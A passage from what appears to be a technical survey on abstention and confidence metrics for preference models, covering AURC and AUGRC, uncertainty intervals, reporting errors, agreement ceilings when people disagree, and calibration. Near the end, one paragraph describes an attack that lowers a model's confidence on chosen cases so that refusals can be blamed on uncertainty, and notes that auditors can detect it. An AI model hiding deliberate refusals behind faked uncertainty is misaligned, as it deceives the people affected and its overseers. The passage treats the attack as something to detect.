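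Traub and colleagues found a real case of this in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. One method had higher accuracy and a better ordering than another, but a worse AURC, mainly because of a few very confident errors among its 446. The photographs behind those few errors were ambiguous or mislabeled. In preference data, a correct label from someone with a minority view can have the same effect.

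They also compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. To check that these changes were not noise, they drew 500 resamples of each test set and ran significance tests on the resulting ranks. These tests are weaker evidence than they appear, because resamples of the same test set are not independent observations, and drawing more of them would make even a tiny difference significant. The changes in the top three still show that the choice of summary matters in practice.

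Some researchers have considered AUGRC but kept the older measure. In *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) study programs that detect malicious phone apps and refer uncertain ones to analysts. Confident errors worry them most, because no analyst will see them, so they chose excess AURC, which gives such errors extra weight. In their study, excess AURC and AUGRC ranked confidence scores similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91.

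Both groups agree that excess AURC doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy. If two models assign confidence at random and have error rates of 30% and 10%, their excess AURCs on large test sets are about 0.25 and 0.09, although neither orders its answers better than the other. Jürgens and colleagues avoid this by dividing excess AURC by the excess AURC of a random ordering, so that 0 means perfect and 1 means random. The ten-case model scores 0.42. *The Craft of Selective Prediction* (Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports a simpler measure on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. It pairs each error with each correct answer and gives the share of pairs in which the error has the higher confidence. A random ordering scores 0.5 on this measure, and the ten-case model scores 0.29.

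A more recent proposal questions whether errors should all count the same. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a correct answer a value of 1, an error on question $i$ a value of $-L_i$, and an unnecessary refusal a value of $-C_R$, which they set at −2. A model that is right with probability $p$ should then answer if

$$p \ge \frac{L_i - C_R}{1 + L_i}.$$

The threshold is 0.5 if $L_i = 5$ and 0.86 if $L_i = 20$. The values of $L_i$ are based on the judgments of language models, which picked the most and least serious failures from sets of four questions, and people checked a selection. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly and Gemini 3.6 Flash 62%, but Gemini had the higher overall score, 0.823 against 0.730. Half the benchmark consists of questions that a model should refuse, and Gemini refused far more of them. For most of these comparisons,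 Lei and colleagues had no confidence scores, only a record of whether the model answered, so the results give little evidence of how well the models rank their own answers. The idea would suit preference models, because a mismatch is worse on some pairs than on others, but somebody would have to judge how serious a mismatch is on each pair.

AUGRC seems the better default for comparing preference models, because a handful of people with unusual views can't dominate it. AURC is more useful if the model will run at low coverage and confident errors are the main concern. Someone who knows which coverages are realistic can average over those alone, as Traub and colleagues suggest for AUGRC.

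### Choosing a point on the curve

The area under the accuracy-coverage curve helps researchers choose between methods before anyone has chosen a coverage level, but people about to use a model need its accuracy and coverage at the setting they will use.

| Measure | Ten cases | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at 70% coverage | 85.7% | Choosing a model when people can review 30% of cases |
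| Highest coverage with at least 80% accuracy | 70% | Choosing how much to automate when a policy sets the minimum accuracy |
| AURC | 0.164 | Comparing models across all coverages, with most weight on confident errors |
| Excess AURC | 0.100 | Comparing confidence scores for the same set of predictions |
| AUGRC | 0.12 | Comparing models when the coverage is still open |

A measure taken at a single point can change abruptly with a small change in that point. Raising the required accuracy from 85% to 86% lowers the highest available coverage from 70% to 30%, because the model can no longer answer case 4. A report should therefore give results at several points. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification, reports selective risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage, and *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on checking scientific claims, reports it at 80% and 90%. Points at very low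 coverage are less useful, since each is based on only a few answers. *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) warns that the curve may not be available near zero coverage.

People who review undecided cases may find two other figures easier to use: the share of would-be errors that go to a reviewer, and the share of all cases that the model answers wrongly. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) reported both for language models tested on 200 human-rights cases. With a threshold of 0.70, the ten-case model sends two of its three errors to review and answers one case in ten wrongly. The second figure is the generalised risk at 70% coverage.

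### How uncertain the figures are

Abstaining leaves fewer answers from which to estimate accuracy. If $m$ is the number of answered cases and $\hat p$ the share the model gets right, the Wilson interval for the true accuracy is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2m} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m} + \dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{m}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Six correct answers out of seven give an interval from 48.7% to 97.4%, so the ten-case model might do no better than a coin flip. With 600 out of 700, the accuracy is again 85.7%, but the interval runs only from 82.9% to 88.1%. If the same 1,000 test cases supplied only 100 answers, at 10% coverage, an interval around a similar accuracy would be about 14 points wide instead of 5.

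This calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the threshold came from other data. The answers in the kidney survey are not independent, because each participant judged all 28 pairs. Its 8,092 labels therefore carry less information about people in general than 8,092 labels from different people would. The bootstrap is a safer method. It repeatedly draws participants at random with replacement, keeping each participant's labels together, and recalculates the accuracy each time. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

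Using the test set to choose the best of several models also inflates the chosen model's measured accuracy. *Post-Selection Confidence Bounds for Prediction Performance* (2022) proposes confidence intervals that account for this.

To compare two models, one should resample the test cases and evaluate both models on each resample, keeping each case's label together with both models' predictions and confidence scores. The differences across resamples then give a confidence interval for the difference between the models. This works for accuracy at a fixed coverage and for AURC or AUGRC.

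Pairing matters because hard cases tend to be hard for both models. Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 cases. Both are right on 760 and both wrong on 180, only the first is right on 40, and only the second is right on 20. Their accuracies are 80% and 78%. Wrongly treating the results as separate samples gives the 2-point difference a margin of 3.6 points, which is too wide to rule out a tie. The paired calculation uses the 60 cases on which only one model is right, and its margin of 1.5 points does rule out a tie. Overlapping intervals for two models are therefore not evidence that they perform equally well.

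If a study makes many comparisons, some will look significant by chance. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on ten independently simulated datasets and adjusts its paired tests for this with the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard when there are more tests.

Labelling only the cases on which the two models disagree saves money and is enough to compare their accuracy at full coverage, since a case on which both make the same prediction can't favour either. Comparing their AUGRC also requires labels for cases on which they agree, because when both are wrong, the error counts more against the model with higher confidence relative to its other answers. In Kuboyama's 108 comparisons of models on nine datasets, labels for the disagreements settled every comparison of accuracy but none of AUGRC.

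### Common reporting errors

Choosing the threshold on the test set makes abstention look better than it is. Someone who inspects the ten cases might pick 0.70 because it gives the highest accuracy of any threshold that keeps coverage above 30%. Answering every case is always an option, so the best threshold on a test set can never do worse than full coverage, even if confidence is unrelated to correctness. Using more thresholds makes this worse. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) extends AURC to models with two confidence scores and uses the best pair of thresholds at each coverage. Adding a score can then never worsen the result, and the paper describes the measure as an optimistic bound. Jhawar and colleagues avoid this for their own thresholds by setting them on separate validation data and measuring risk on the test data.

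A report needs to include its rule for handling tied confidence scores. In the kidney survey, a model that pools all participants gives only 28 different scores to 8,092 judgments, so at most 28 points on its curve don't depend on how the software sorts ties. If cases 4 to 7 of the ten-case example all had the same confidence, AURC would be 0.164 if the error came first among them and 0.103 if it came last. *ShiftGuard* and Herzog and colleagues use the average over all possible orders, which gives 0.131. Jhawar and colleagues break ties by position in the dataset, which is reproducible but arbitrary.

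If a researcher deletes every tie, meaning every pair on which people had no preference, the remaining pairs are easier and both accuracy and coverage can rise. The researcher should report how many ties they removed and what the model did on them.

Some scoring schemes give an abstention half a point. With a threshold of 0.70, the ten-case model would score 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 out of 10, compared with 7 for answering everything. Half credit implicitly sets the penalty for abstaining to $d = 0.5$, the level at which abstaining between two options stops being useful. A model that answers nothing still scores 50%. If the evaluator wants a single score, it is better to state the penalty explicitly, as Lei and colleagues do. Jhawar and colleagues give full credit for abstaining on cases that their simulator marks as ambiguous and none for abstaining on the others. On this measure, two methods differed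 by 1.9 points even though their selective risks at 80% coverage were nearly equal (3.80% and 3.82%). Ordinary preference labels don't identify ambiguous cases unless people can report their own indecision.

Coverage can also drift from its target. A threshold that lets through 80% of the validation cases might let through 72% of the test cases, and the accuracy should then be plotted at 72% coverage. Herzog and colleagues reset their threshold every month using the previous six months' scores, aiming for 400 referrals a month. The number of apps to check ranged from about 1,700 to 5,600 a month, so exactly 400 referrals would mean a coverage of 76% in the quietest month and 93% in the busiest. They therefore compare the actual referral rate with the target rate for each month.

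### A reporting template

The most useful figures to report are the counts of right, wrong and undecided cases, because a reader can use them to calculate coverage, selective accuracy and the loss for any abstention penalty $d$. If the cases fall into groups that matter to the people affected, the report should also give these counts for each group.

| Item | Entry for the ten-case example |
|---|---|
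| Test cases and labels | 10 invented cases with one label each; none removed |
| Confidence score | Predicted winner's probability; no ties |
| Threshold and its source | 0.70, chosen on these same cases, so the accuracy is optimistic |
| Target coverage | None |
| Realised coverage | 70% (95% interval 40% to 89%) |
| Right, wrong, undecided | 6, 1, 3 |
| Selective accuracy | 85.7% (49% to 97%, ignoring the choice of threshold) |
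| Accuracy at full coverage | 70% (40% to 89%) |
| Baselines at 70% coverage | 70% for random abstention, 100% for perfect ordering |
| Predictions on undecided cases | 1 of 3 right |
| Areas, averaged over ten coverages | AURC 0.164, excess AURC 0.100, AUGRC 0.12 |
| Comparison with another model | None; otherwise the difference at equal coverage, with a paired interval |

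## What agreement means when people disagree

Each of the ten invented cases has one human label. When people disagree, the model's accuracy depends on whose choice is used as the label. It could come from the majority, a person drawn at random, or one named person, such as a doctor who will use the model. Each of these options has its own agreement ceiling, the highest agreement any model could reach.

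### The ceiling for each target

Let $q(x)$ be the share of people who choose A in case $x$, and let $m(x) = \max(q(x), 1-q(x))$ be the majority's share. If the label is the majority's choice, a model that always picks that option agrees with the label 100% of the time, so the ceiling on agreement is 100%. But researchers often take the label from a small panel, and then the ceiling can be lower. When $m(x) = 0.6$, a panel of three sides with the population's majority only 64.8% of the time. No model can predict who will be on the panel, so the ceiling for that case is also 64.8%.

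Against a randomly drawn person, the model is right with probability $q(x)$ if it picks A and $1-q(x)$ if it picks B. The majority's option is again the best choice, and the ceiling over the answered cases is

$$\frac{E[m(x)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}.$$

One measure in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) compares a model's confidence with a single label drawn from the annotators' answers, because this is closer to what a user would encounter in practice.

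A named person may answer the same question differently on different days. If person $i$ chooses A with probability $s_i(x)$, the best prediction is that person's usual choice, and the accuracy ceiling is $E[\max(s_i(x), 1-s_i(x))]$. Averaged over people, this is at least as high as the ceiling for a random person, because a model that can tailor its predictions to each person could also give everyone the same one. The ceiling is 100% if people never change their answers, however much they disagree with each other, but 60% if everyone picks A 60% of the time. A survey that asks each person once can't distinguish the second case from one in which 60% of people always pick A and the rest never do.

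### Higher agreement without more skill

Suppose people split 95 to 5 on half the cases and 60 to 40 on the other half, and the model always picks the majority's option. It agrees with the majority 100% of the time at any coverage. It agrees with a random person $(0.95 + 0.60)/2 = 77.5\%$ of the time if it answers every case, and 95% of the time if it answers only the 95-to-5 cases.

| Target | Ceiling at full coverage | Ceiling on the 95–5 half |
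|---|---|---|
| Majority of the population | 100% | 100% |
| Majority of a panel of three | 82.0% | 99.3% |
| A randomly drawn person | 77.5% | 95% |
| A named person, averaged over people | 77.5% to 100% | 95% to 100% |

The model is at the random-person ceiling both times. It had to recognise which cases were divided, but it is no better at choosing an answer than before. The 17.5-point gain comes entirely from easier cases. So does the gain from leaving five kidney pairs undecided, because that calculation assumed the fitted probabilities were correct and therefore compared two ceilings.

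Abstaining may still be worthwhile. In the 95/60 example, it reduces how often the model contradicts a randomly drawn person from 22.5% of all cases to 2.5%.

### Measuring agreement against the ceiling

One way to separate the model's skill from how easy the cases are is to divide its agreement by the ceiling on the same answered cases. For the model above, the ratio is 1 at both coverages, which correctly shows no change in skill.

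However, the ratio can mislead when the model is imperfect. A second model might pick the majority's option in 90% of cases in each half. Its agreement with a random person would be 86% on the 95–5 half and 58% on the 60–40 half, or 72% overall. Dividing by the ceiling gives 0.93 at full coverage and 0.91 on the 95–5 half alone. The model seems to get worse when it abstains on the 60–40 half, because a wrong pick loses more agreement when nearly everyone prefers the other option.

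Subtracting the 50% that a coin flip would achieve fixes this. If the model picks the majority's option with probability $s$ on a case with majority share $m$, its expected agreement is $sm + (1-s)(1-m)$, and so

$$\text{agreement} - \tfrac12 = (2s-1)\left(m - \tfrac12\right).$$

Dividing by the ceiling minus one half leaves $2s-1$, which is 0.8 for the second model at both coverages. This ratio seems better for comparing coverages, but it becomes unstable when the answered cases are almost evenly split, because the denominator is then close to zero.

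Both versions need an estimate of the ceiling, and a few labels per case aren't enough to estimate it directly. If three people judge a pair on which the population splits 60–40, the majority's share of the panel averages 76%, so the estimated ceiling is 16 points too high on average. With one label per case, the estimate is always 100%. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this kind of bias in ceilings derived from entropy.

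Agreement between two people is easier to estimate than the highest accuracy a model can reach, but it can be lower. Two random people agree on a case with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$, which averages 71.25% in the 95/60 example, while a model can reach 77.5%. A model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it has no information that they lack. *Learn2Agree* (2021) uses the ratio of model–annotator agreement to annotator–annotator agreement, which exceeds 1 when the model does better than the average annotator.

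Two labels per case do at least put bounds on the ceiling. If $t$ is the rate at which two people agree, then

$$t \;\le\; \text{ceiling} \;\le\; \frac{1 + \sqrt{2t-1}}{2}.$$

The ceiling equals the lower bound if every case is either unanimous or evenly split, and the upper bound if every case has the same split. In the example, it must lie between 71% and 83%. Some public preference datasets have several labels per comparison and can support such estimates. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM.

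### When one person gives different answers

How often a person contradicts themselves limits how accurately a model can predict their choices, and researchers can learn how often that happens only by asking the same question again. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that did this with choices between kidney patients. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, once per session in the first study and twice in the second. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their features so that participants would be less likely to notice the repeats. The analysis covers 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

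For each repeated pair, the researchers measured stability, the share of a person's answers that matched their own more frequent choice. Stability also estimates the named-person ceiling. It was about 99% on pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Four of the repeated pairs divided people.

| Divided pair | Share choosing the more popular patient (random-person ceiling) | Average stability (named-person ceiling) | Answers that departed from the usual choice |
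|---|---|---|---|
| First study | 59.0% | 89.7% | 10.3% |
| Second study, pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 14.2% |
| Second study, pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| Second study, pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 12.1% |

In pair 2 of the second study, one patient would gain 20 years of life against the other's 10 and could work longer hours, but had no elderly dependents, had waited less time and was obese. The group was almost evenly split, but individuals mostly made the same choice each time, so most of the disagreement was between people. A model that gives everyone the same prediction can match only about 53% of these answers, while one that predicts each person's usual choice could match about 86%.

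The stability figures are slightly too high as estimates of the ceiling. Someone who tossed a coin for every answer would still seem about 62% stable after ten answers, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. Two answers from the same person also agree less often than the stability figure. If everyone were 86% stable, two answers would differ about 24% of the time, so a person's last answer is a worse guide to their next answer than their usual one.

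Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people answer inconsistently. On all three divided pairs in the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. Their choices were also less stable when a Bradley-Terry model of those choices gave the two patients similar scores. On the divided pairs, the correlation between stability and the score gap was 0.43. So a personal model that abstains when the gap is small will tend to skip the pairs on which its user is least consistent. This could raise its selective accuracy for the same reason as in the 95/60 example, even though the model covers only one person's choices.

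### Noise or a change of view

A participant who chooses patient A in five sessions and then B in the next five has a stability of 50%, the same as someone who switches between them at random. But a model that copied the participant's previous answer would be wrong only once in nine predictions. The named-person ceiling is low if the variation is noise, but may be high if the person has changed their mind and the model tracks the change.

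Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for both in a larger study. They analysed 404 people who completed three to five sessions of kidney choices, with six pairs repeated twice per session. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between a person's models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart in time (correlation −0.12).

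Differences between fitted models are weak evidence of a changed view, because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, random-forest models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 79.6% of possible pairs. Models of simulated participants who followed one fixed rule agreed on only 88.6%. More than half of the apparent change would therefore have appeared even if people had been perfectly consistent.

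Keswani and colleagues found that a neural network trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable both in their repeated answers and in their fitted models than for people who were stable in both. The highest achievable accuracy is also lower for the unstable group, so the gap isn't necessarily a fault in the network. In three of the four sessions tested, errors for that group became significantly more common as more questions passed since training, which random variation around a fixed preference would not produce.

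Even real drift doesn't show which answers deserve more weight. Participants with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions. If they had worked out what mattered to them, their later answers are the better target, but if they had become tired, the earlier ones are. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't settle this from choices alone and need people's reasons too. In a separate interview study, *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 4 of 20 people changed their opinions during the discussion and 6 expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Some of the survey participants who kept switching might have declined to choose if they had been allowed to.

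If the variation is noise, researchers can score a model against each person's stable opinion instead of a single answer. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes such a method by Gordon and colleagues, which estimates each annotator's primary label and counts it as the truth for that annotator. A model that tailors its answers to each annotator could then score 100%, but a model that gives everyone the same answer will still be wrong for everyone in the minority. Reported performance fell sharply under this method.

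### Disagreement in preference data for language models

People also contradict themselves when they compare a chatbot's responses. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared responses written with and without access to their personal information. Ten of them repeated 75 judgments after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for preferences they had initially called strong and 58.6% for slight ones.

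The study's model predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy at full coverage and 88.8% on the most confident quarter. Full coverage here means the 291 strong preferences among 821 usable judgments, so the most confident quarter is only about 9% of the judgments. The paper describes 72.8% as approaching the repeat rate of 73.9%, but that rate is imprecise (34 matches out of 46) and isn't the ceiling on accuracy. If two answers from one person are independent draws between two options, the ceiling is between 74% and 85% by the bounds above, so the model may have much more room to improve than the paper's comparison suggests. The 88.8% is compatible with that ceiling because people may be more consistent on the most confident quarter, but only repeat judgments on those pairs could show how much.

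Inconsistency can change the majority label too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. When two prompts differed only in wording, 16.7% of the paired ratings from the same person were more than 30 points apart. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would flip if the same number of annotators were removed at random. The direction of the change is more informative, because consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so inconsistency didn't simply cancel out. Part of this difference could come from the scale, since someone who rates most prompts near 100 has little room to vary.

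A forced choice can also create disagreement where people would accept either option. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants which of three responses to a prompt were acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, and a single-winner label would discard all but one of them. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and independent judgments at that rate would produce two or more majority-accepted responses on about 80% of prompts. Still, if people would accept either option, a mismatch with a forced choice does little harm.

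Automatic scores correlate less with human ratings when people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between reward models' scores and average human ratings was 0.33 over all examples. It ranged from −0.01 to 0.34 on subsets chosen for high disagreement between pairs of annotators. Some decline is expected because average ratings tend to cluster near the middle of the scale when people disagree.

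### Whether to abstain on divided questions

There is a good case for abstaining when people split 60 to 40 on a pair. Whichever option the model picks, at least two people in five would have chosen the other, and the pick alone doesn't show how divided people were. With a split as close as 52.9 to 47.1 among 52 participants, it isn't clear which option the wider population prefers.

The objection is that abstaining can hide minority views, just as majority labels do. In the 95/60 example, suppose the same 5% of people dissent on every easy case and, like everyone else, side with the majority on 60% of the divided cases.

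| Group | Agreement at full coverage | Agreement when the model abstains on divided cases |
|---|---|---|
| The 5% who always dissent on easy cases | 30% | 0% |
| The other 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Everyone | 77.5% | 95% |

Abstaining removes the only cases on which the model agreed with the small group. If the dissenters were different people each time, everyone would have 95% agreement on the answered cases, and the overall figures would be the same. Reaching the random-person ceiling doesn't help either, because that ceiling already includes the minority's choices as unavoidable errors.

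Predicting each person's labels separately only partly solves the problem. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) tested models that do this and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with the others. The number of labels an annotator had supplied made no significant difference, so collecting more data from dissenters may not be enough.

Reporting results per person would at least expose the problem. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) scores each annotator separately and averages the scores equally, so that people who supplied many labels don't dominate. A preference model that abstains should be scored this way on the cases it answers, and its coverage for each person should also be reported if the threshold varies between people. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this field, cautions that breaking results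 down by group reveals disparities but doesn't define what would count as fair.

The objection is strongest against a model that abstains without recording why. Majority labels remove the views of the 40% from the data, but a model that abstains can pass on the case with the 60–40 split attached, so that whoever decides it knows that people disagree. On the cases that the model answers, the views of the 5% stay hidden unless the developers also publish those splits and check whether the same people are always on the losing side.

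## Where a preference model's confidence comes from

When a model leaves a case undecided, it can report a 60–40 split only if its confidence score reflects that split. Designers usually take the confidence score from something the model already computes, such as the gap between two options' scores, but that quantity may not measure how likely the prediction is to be right.

### Four kinds of score

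The simplest choice for a Bradley-Terry model is the size of the score gap,

$$\kappa(A,B) = |s_A - s_B|.$$

Reward models, which score a language model's responses and usually learn from pairwise comparisons, provide the same gap between two responses' scores. Its size depends on training as well as on people's preferences. If the label for a pair is A, the standard training loss is $-\ln P(A \succ B)$, which keeps falling as the gap widens in A's favor. Suppose people would split 60–40 on a pair, but the dataset contains only one person's choice. Raising the predicted probability of that choice from 0.60 to 0.99 reduces the loss from 0.51 to 0.01. A flexible model can therefore learn a large gap on a pair that divides people.

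A language model that chooses between A and B computes a number $z_j$, called a logit, for each possible answer $j$. The confidence score is then the probability of the chosen label,

$$\kappa = \max_j \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

With two options, ranking cases by the probability of the preferred option gives the same order as ranking them by the gap between the two logits. A typical failure comes from the prompt. If a model gives a probability of 0.80 to whichever patient the prompt lists first, its confidence is 0.80 on every pair and doesn't depend on the patients. Averaging the probability of patient A over both orders gives 0.50, which reveals the problem. Errors that don't depend on the prompt are harder to catch. *A Linear Expectation Constraint for Selective Prediction and Routing with False-Discovery Control* (2025) notes that uncertainty measured from logits, or from the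 consistency of repeated answers, can stay low when a model is overconfident in a wrong answer.

Researchers can also ask a language model to write its confidence as a percentage $c$ and use $\kappa = c/100$. This works even if the model's probabilities aren't available. But the written number may not match the probability with which the model picks that answer, and it can be very coarse. If the model writes 90% on eight of ten cases, no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones among those eight.

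The fourth kind of score needs several models, trained from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. If model $k$ of $K$ gives option A a probability $p_k$, the average and the disagreement are

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k, \qquad v = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \bar p)^2,$$

and the ensemble can abstain when $v$ is large or when $\bar p$ is close to one half. Simulated Annotators gets similar votes from a single language model by prompting it to imitate different people. Ensembles fail when their members share a mistake, which is likely if they have the same features and similar training data.

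### Divided people and missing knowledge

A small score gap can mean that people disagree or that the model has too little data to tell what they prefer. Suppose 180 of 300 people choose A on one pair, and 3 of 5 choose A on another. A model fitted to each pair separately predicts 60% for both, with the same gap of 0.405. But the Wilson interval for the true share runs from 54% to 65% on the first pair and from 23% to 88% on the second.

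More labels would not raise agreement with a random person on the first pair, because about 40% of people really do prefer B. On the second pair, more labels might show that 90% of people prefer A, and the model could then predict a random person's choice 90% of the time.

An ensemble can tell the two pairs apart. Suppose five models, each fitted to a different resample of the labels, give probabilities of 0.58, 0.61, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.58 on the first pair, and 0.80, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.40 on the second. Both sets average 0.60. The variance of a single predicted label splits into two parts:

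$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + v.$$

The first part estimates how divided people are, and $v$ estimates how much the prediction depends on which labels happened to be in the training set. The total is 0.24 for both pairs, but $v$ is 0.0004 for the first pair and 0.032 for the second.

Chow's rule treats both kinds of doubt alike, because only the probability of a mismatch affects the expected loss. Separating them helps in deciding where to buy more labels, which are worth paying for on the second pair but probably not on the first.

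A large gap in scores doesn't rule out missing knowledge either. The kidney survey described patients aged 30 or 70. Among light drinkers without cancer, the younger patient's score is 2.659 higher, or about 0.066 per year of age. If a designer assumes that the score changes linearly with age, the model predicts that 87% of people would choose a one-year-old over a 30-year-old. No participant judged a child, so the prediction rests entirely on that assumption, and the gap grows as the patient's age moves further from the ages in the survey. An ensemble might not help, because every member that assumes a straight line would fit nearly the same slope and make nearly the same prediction.

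One remedy is to penalise answers in regions with little data, as *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees* (2019) does. The penalty makes the model more likely to abstain on groups with few observations, such as minority populations. This avoids unsupported predictions, but it would also leave people in small groups without a prediction more often.

### Calibration and ordering

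A confidence score is used in two ways. It orders the cases, which determines the risk-coverage curve, and it supplies the probabilities that Chow's rule compares with the penalty for abstaining. A model that is 70% accurate and gives every case a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, but its score is useless for choosing which cases to answer. Another model might rank every correct answer above every error but be poorly calibrated because it gives them all a confidence between 0.50 and 0.55.

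The ten invented cases have an average confidence of 77.4% and an accuracy of 70%, so the model is somewhat overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by a number $T$. With two options, it divides every score gap by $T$:

$$P_T(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)/T}}.$$

| | Original confidence | With $T = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 77.4% | 71.4% |
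| Confidence in case 1 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Confidence in case 4, the most confident error | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Cases answered at a threshold of 0.80 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 3 |
| Cases answered at a threshold of 0.70 | 1 to 7 | 1 to 5 |
| A threshold that gives 70% coverage | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| AURC | 0.164 | 0.164 |

Recalibrating confidence with a strictly increasing function $\phi$ leaves the curve unchanged because it keeps the cases in the same order. A case has $\kappa(x) \ge \tau$ exactly when $\phi(\kappa(x)) \ge \phi(\tau)$, so recalibration changes the threshold that gives each set of answers but not which sets are available.

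Recalibration can still improve a decision. With a penalty of $d = 0.2$ for each abstention, Chow's threshold is 0.80, and the original scores give a total loss of 2. With the recalibrated scores, the model answers three cases correctly and abstains on the other seven, for a loss of 1.4. The choice of $T$ relied on the labels of these same ten cases, so the example shows how recalibration can help but doesn't estimate the benefit on new cases.

 

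Some recalibration methods never reverse the order of cases by confidence but can create ties. Isotonic regression, for example, fits a function that can have flat stretches. Fitted to the ten cases, it gives a confidence of 1.00 to cases 1 to 3, 0.75 to cases 4 to 7 and 0.33 to cases 8 to 10. Without breaking ties, the model can then only have a coverage of 30%, 70% or 100%.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can also change how cases rank by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives an example in which one case has logits of (−2, −3, −3) and another has (0, −0.1, −3). The first case has the higher confidence at $T = 1$ (0.576 versus 0.512) but the lower confidence at $T = 3$ (0.411 versus 0.428). This could happen in a preference model that can predict a tie. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are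 rare because two cases have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, because a pair swaps whenever the temperature at which their confidences cross lies between the old temperature and the new one. Their measurements are better evidence that the effect is small.

Checking calibration can also expose tampering. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) describes an attack that lowers a model's confidence on chosen kinds of cases while keeping its predictions accurate. An institution could use it to turn people away and blame the model's uncertainty. Because accuracy on those cases is much higher than the model's confidence, an auditor with suitable labelled cases can detect the attack.

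### The gap to perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot also studied why real models fall short of perfect ordering. If $a$ is accuracy at full coverage and $\text{acc}_c$ is selective accuracy at coverage $c$, the gap is

$$\Delta(c) = \min(1, a/c) - \text{acc}_c.$$

Its average over all coverages is the excess AURC. They bound the gap measured on a test set by a sum of five terms:

$$\widehat\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

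| Term | Meaning | Example in a preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Errors that remain even if the model always picks the likelier label | The 40% who dissent on a 60–40 pair |
| Approximation error | Accuracy lost because the model doesn't pick the likelier label | A single score per option when majorities form a cycle |
| Ranking error | Accuracy lost by answering the wrong cases | Answering a 60–40 pair and skipping a 95–5 pair |
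| Statistical noise | Chance variation, which shrinks with the square root of the test set's size | A test set of only ten cases |
| Miscellaneous | Incomplete training, or new cases unlike the training data | Patients from a different hospital |

The ranking term has a simple formula. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the model's prediction on case $x$ matches the label, $A_c$ the cases it answers, and $A_c^*$ the same share of cases with the highest $\eta(x)$. Then

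$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c) = E[\eta(X) \mid A_c^*] - E[\eta(X) \mid A_c].$$

The five terms are not shares of the gap, although the paper calls them an error budget. As the table defines them, the first two alone add up to the selective risk, which is never smaller than the gap. At full coverage, for instance, the gap is always zero, but Bayes noise alone is 22.5 points in the earlier example with equal numbers of 95–5 and 60–40 cases. The table's definition of approximation error differs from the paper's printed formula, which is zero whenever a two-label model predicts label 1, even wrongly, and the bound can then fail.

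A step in the proof gives a more useful, exact split:

$$\Delta(c) = \left(\min(1,a/c) - E[\eta(X) \mid A_c^*]\right) + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}}(c).$$

The part in brackets would remain even with the best possible confidence score. In the 95/60 example at 50% coverage, it is 5 points, because nobody can tell in advance which labels will come from the 5% who disagree. Random abstention would add a ranking error of 17.5 points, which a better score could remove.

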